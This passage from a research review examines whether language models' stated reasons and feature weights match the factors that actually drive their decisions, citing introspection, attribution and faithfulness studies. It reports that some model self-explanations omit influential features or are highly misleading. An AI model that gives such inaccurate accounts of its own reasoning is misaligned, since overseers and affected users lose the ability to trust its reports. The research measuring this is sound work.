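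Unlike a comparison of ranks or signs, the correlation takes magnitude into account, but only relative magnitude. If the true weights were 100, 40 and −20 and the reported weights were 60, 30 and 0, the correlation would be 1, even though the reported 0 wrongly implies that the third attribute had no effect. The weights the model uses are also estimated from a limited number of choices, so even a perfectly accurate report would probably score below 1.

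Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with the Qwen3 family of open models and tracked the largest one during training:

| Qwen3 32B | Weights in use and assigned weights | Reported weights and weights in use |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later in training | 0.92 | 0.83 |

This is the best evidence that poor self-knowledge causes mismatches. The questions and scoring were the same at both stages, so they can't explain why the reports improved so much more than the choices. The model was never trained to report its weights. Smaller models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices, and nobody has explained why.

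Atkinson and colleagues also measured which of the models' newly trained components mattered for choosing and which for reporting, then compared the two patterns. The average similarity, where 1 means identical patterns, was 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for models with inaccurate ones. The two groups' scores overlap, so a low score for one model is only weak evidence that its reports are inaccurate.

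Accurate reports don't prove that a model observes its own decisions. Plunkett and colleagues note that training on the choices may simply have taught the models to state the right weights as well. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found a similar problem in other studies in which models predicted labels computed from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input text did about as well. The source of an accurate report matters little to someone who only wants the right reasons for a refusal, but it matters more if the bank changes the model or the task, because a report based on stored knowledge could then be out of date.

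### Unfaithful reports or a poor standard

Outside such experiments, nobody knows the true weights, so low agreement could reflect a fault in the explanation or in the test. AlMarri et al. and Li et al. take it mainly as evidence that language models misreport their reasons. Herrewijnen, Muscato et al. (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that tests based on changing the input are unsuitable for language models, because the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs and removing a comma can change a prediction. Many of these tests also assume that each part of the input contributes independently.

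Asking for an explanation can also change the decision. AlMarri and colleagues avoided this by asking about features in a separate prompt, but as a result the model's answers don't explain any particular decision.

Attributions can also be wrong, as tests with known rules show. Delaunay planted rules in the instructions of several models, including rules that either of two triggers could activate. Once one trigger has pushed the probability close to 1, the other can barely raise it further. SHAP values computed from probabilities identified 57% to 82% of these trigger pairs, depending on the model, while those computed from log-odds identified 89% to 100%. A model that correctly named both triggers could appear unfaithful because the researcher computed SHAP values from probabilities.

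Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, show how much the assessment of a model's explanation depends on the standard used. They tested five recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, one at four levels of reasoning effort. In one task, the model matched a client with one of 13 financial advisers and named the three client features that had influenced it most. They scored each feature for necessity (how often changing it changed the chosen adviser) and sufficiency (how often the choice stayed the same with all the other client features hidden).

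The order stated in the models' explanations agreed with necessity and sufficiency about as well as those two standards agreed with each other. Its average correlation was 0.349 with necessity and 0.354 with sufficiency, while the correlation between the two standards was only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model.

In about 58% of the responses, at least one feature the model left out scored higher than the weakest feature it named. This is weaker evidence against the explanations than it may seem, because it compares the highest-scoring of 15 unnamed features with the lowest-scoring of three named ones, and each score comes from only three trials. Still, some omissions probably reflect poor self-knowledge. For GPT-5.4, the share of responses with such an omission under the sufficiency standard fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest effort.

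Asking the models the same question again changed 93% of the entries in the top three when they could describe features in their own words, but only 24% when they were given a fixed list of feature names. Much of the apparent inconsistency came from paraphrases, which a scorer could easily mistake for different features.

Some of these objections have remedies. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) deals with varying answers by comparing a factor's causal effect with the probability that the model's explanations cite it, so the score doesn't depend on a single response. Herrewijnen and colleagues don't reject faithfulness as a goal. They concede that a prediction staying the same after the features it supposedly depended on are removed can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation.

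*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations without attributions, by measuring whether reading a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related cases. For 18 models, including versions of Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, explanations improved predictions by 11% to 37% on a normalized scale. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that they contain some self-knowledge. But 5% to 15% of these self-explanations were highly misleading.
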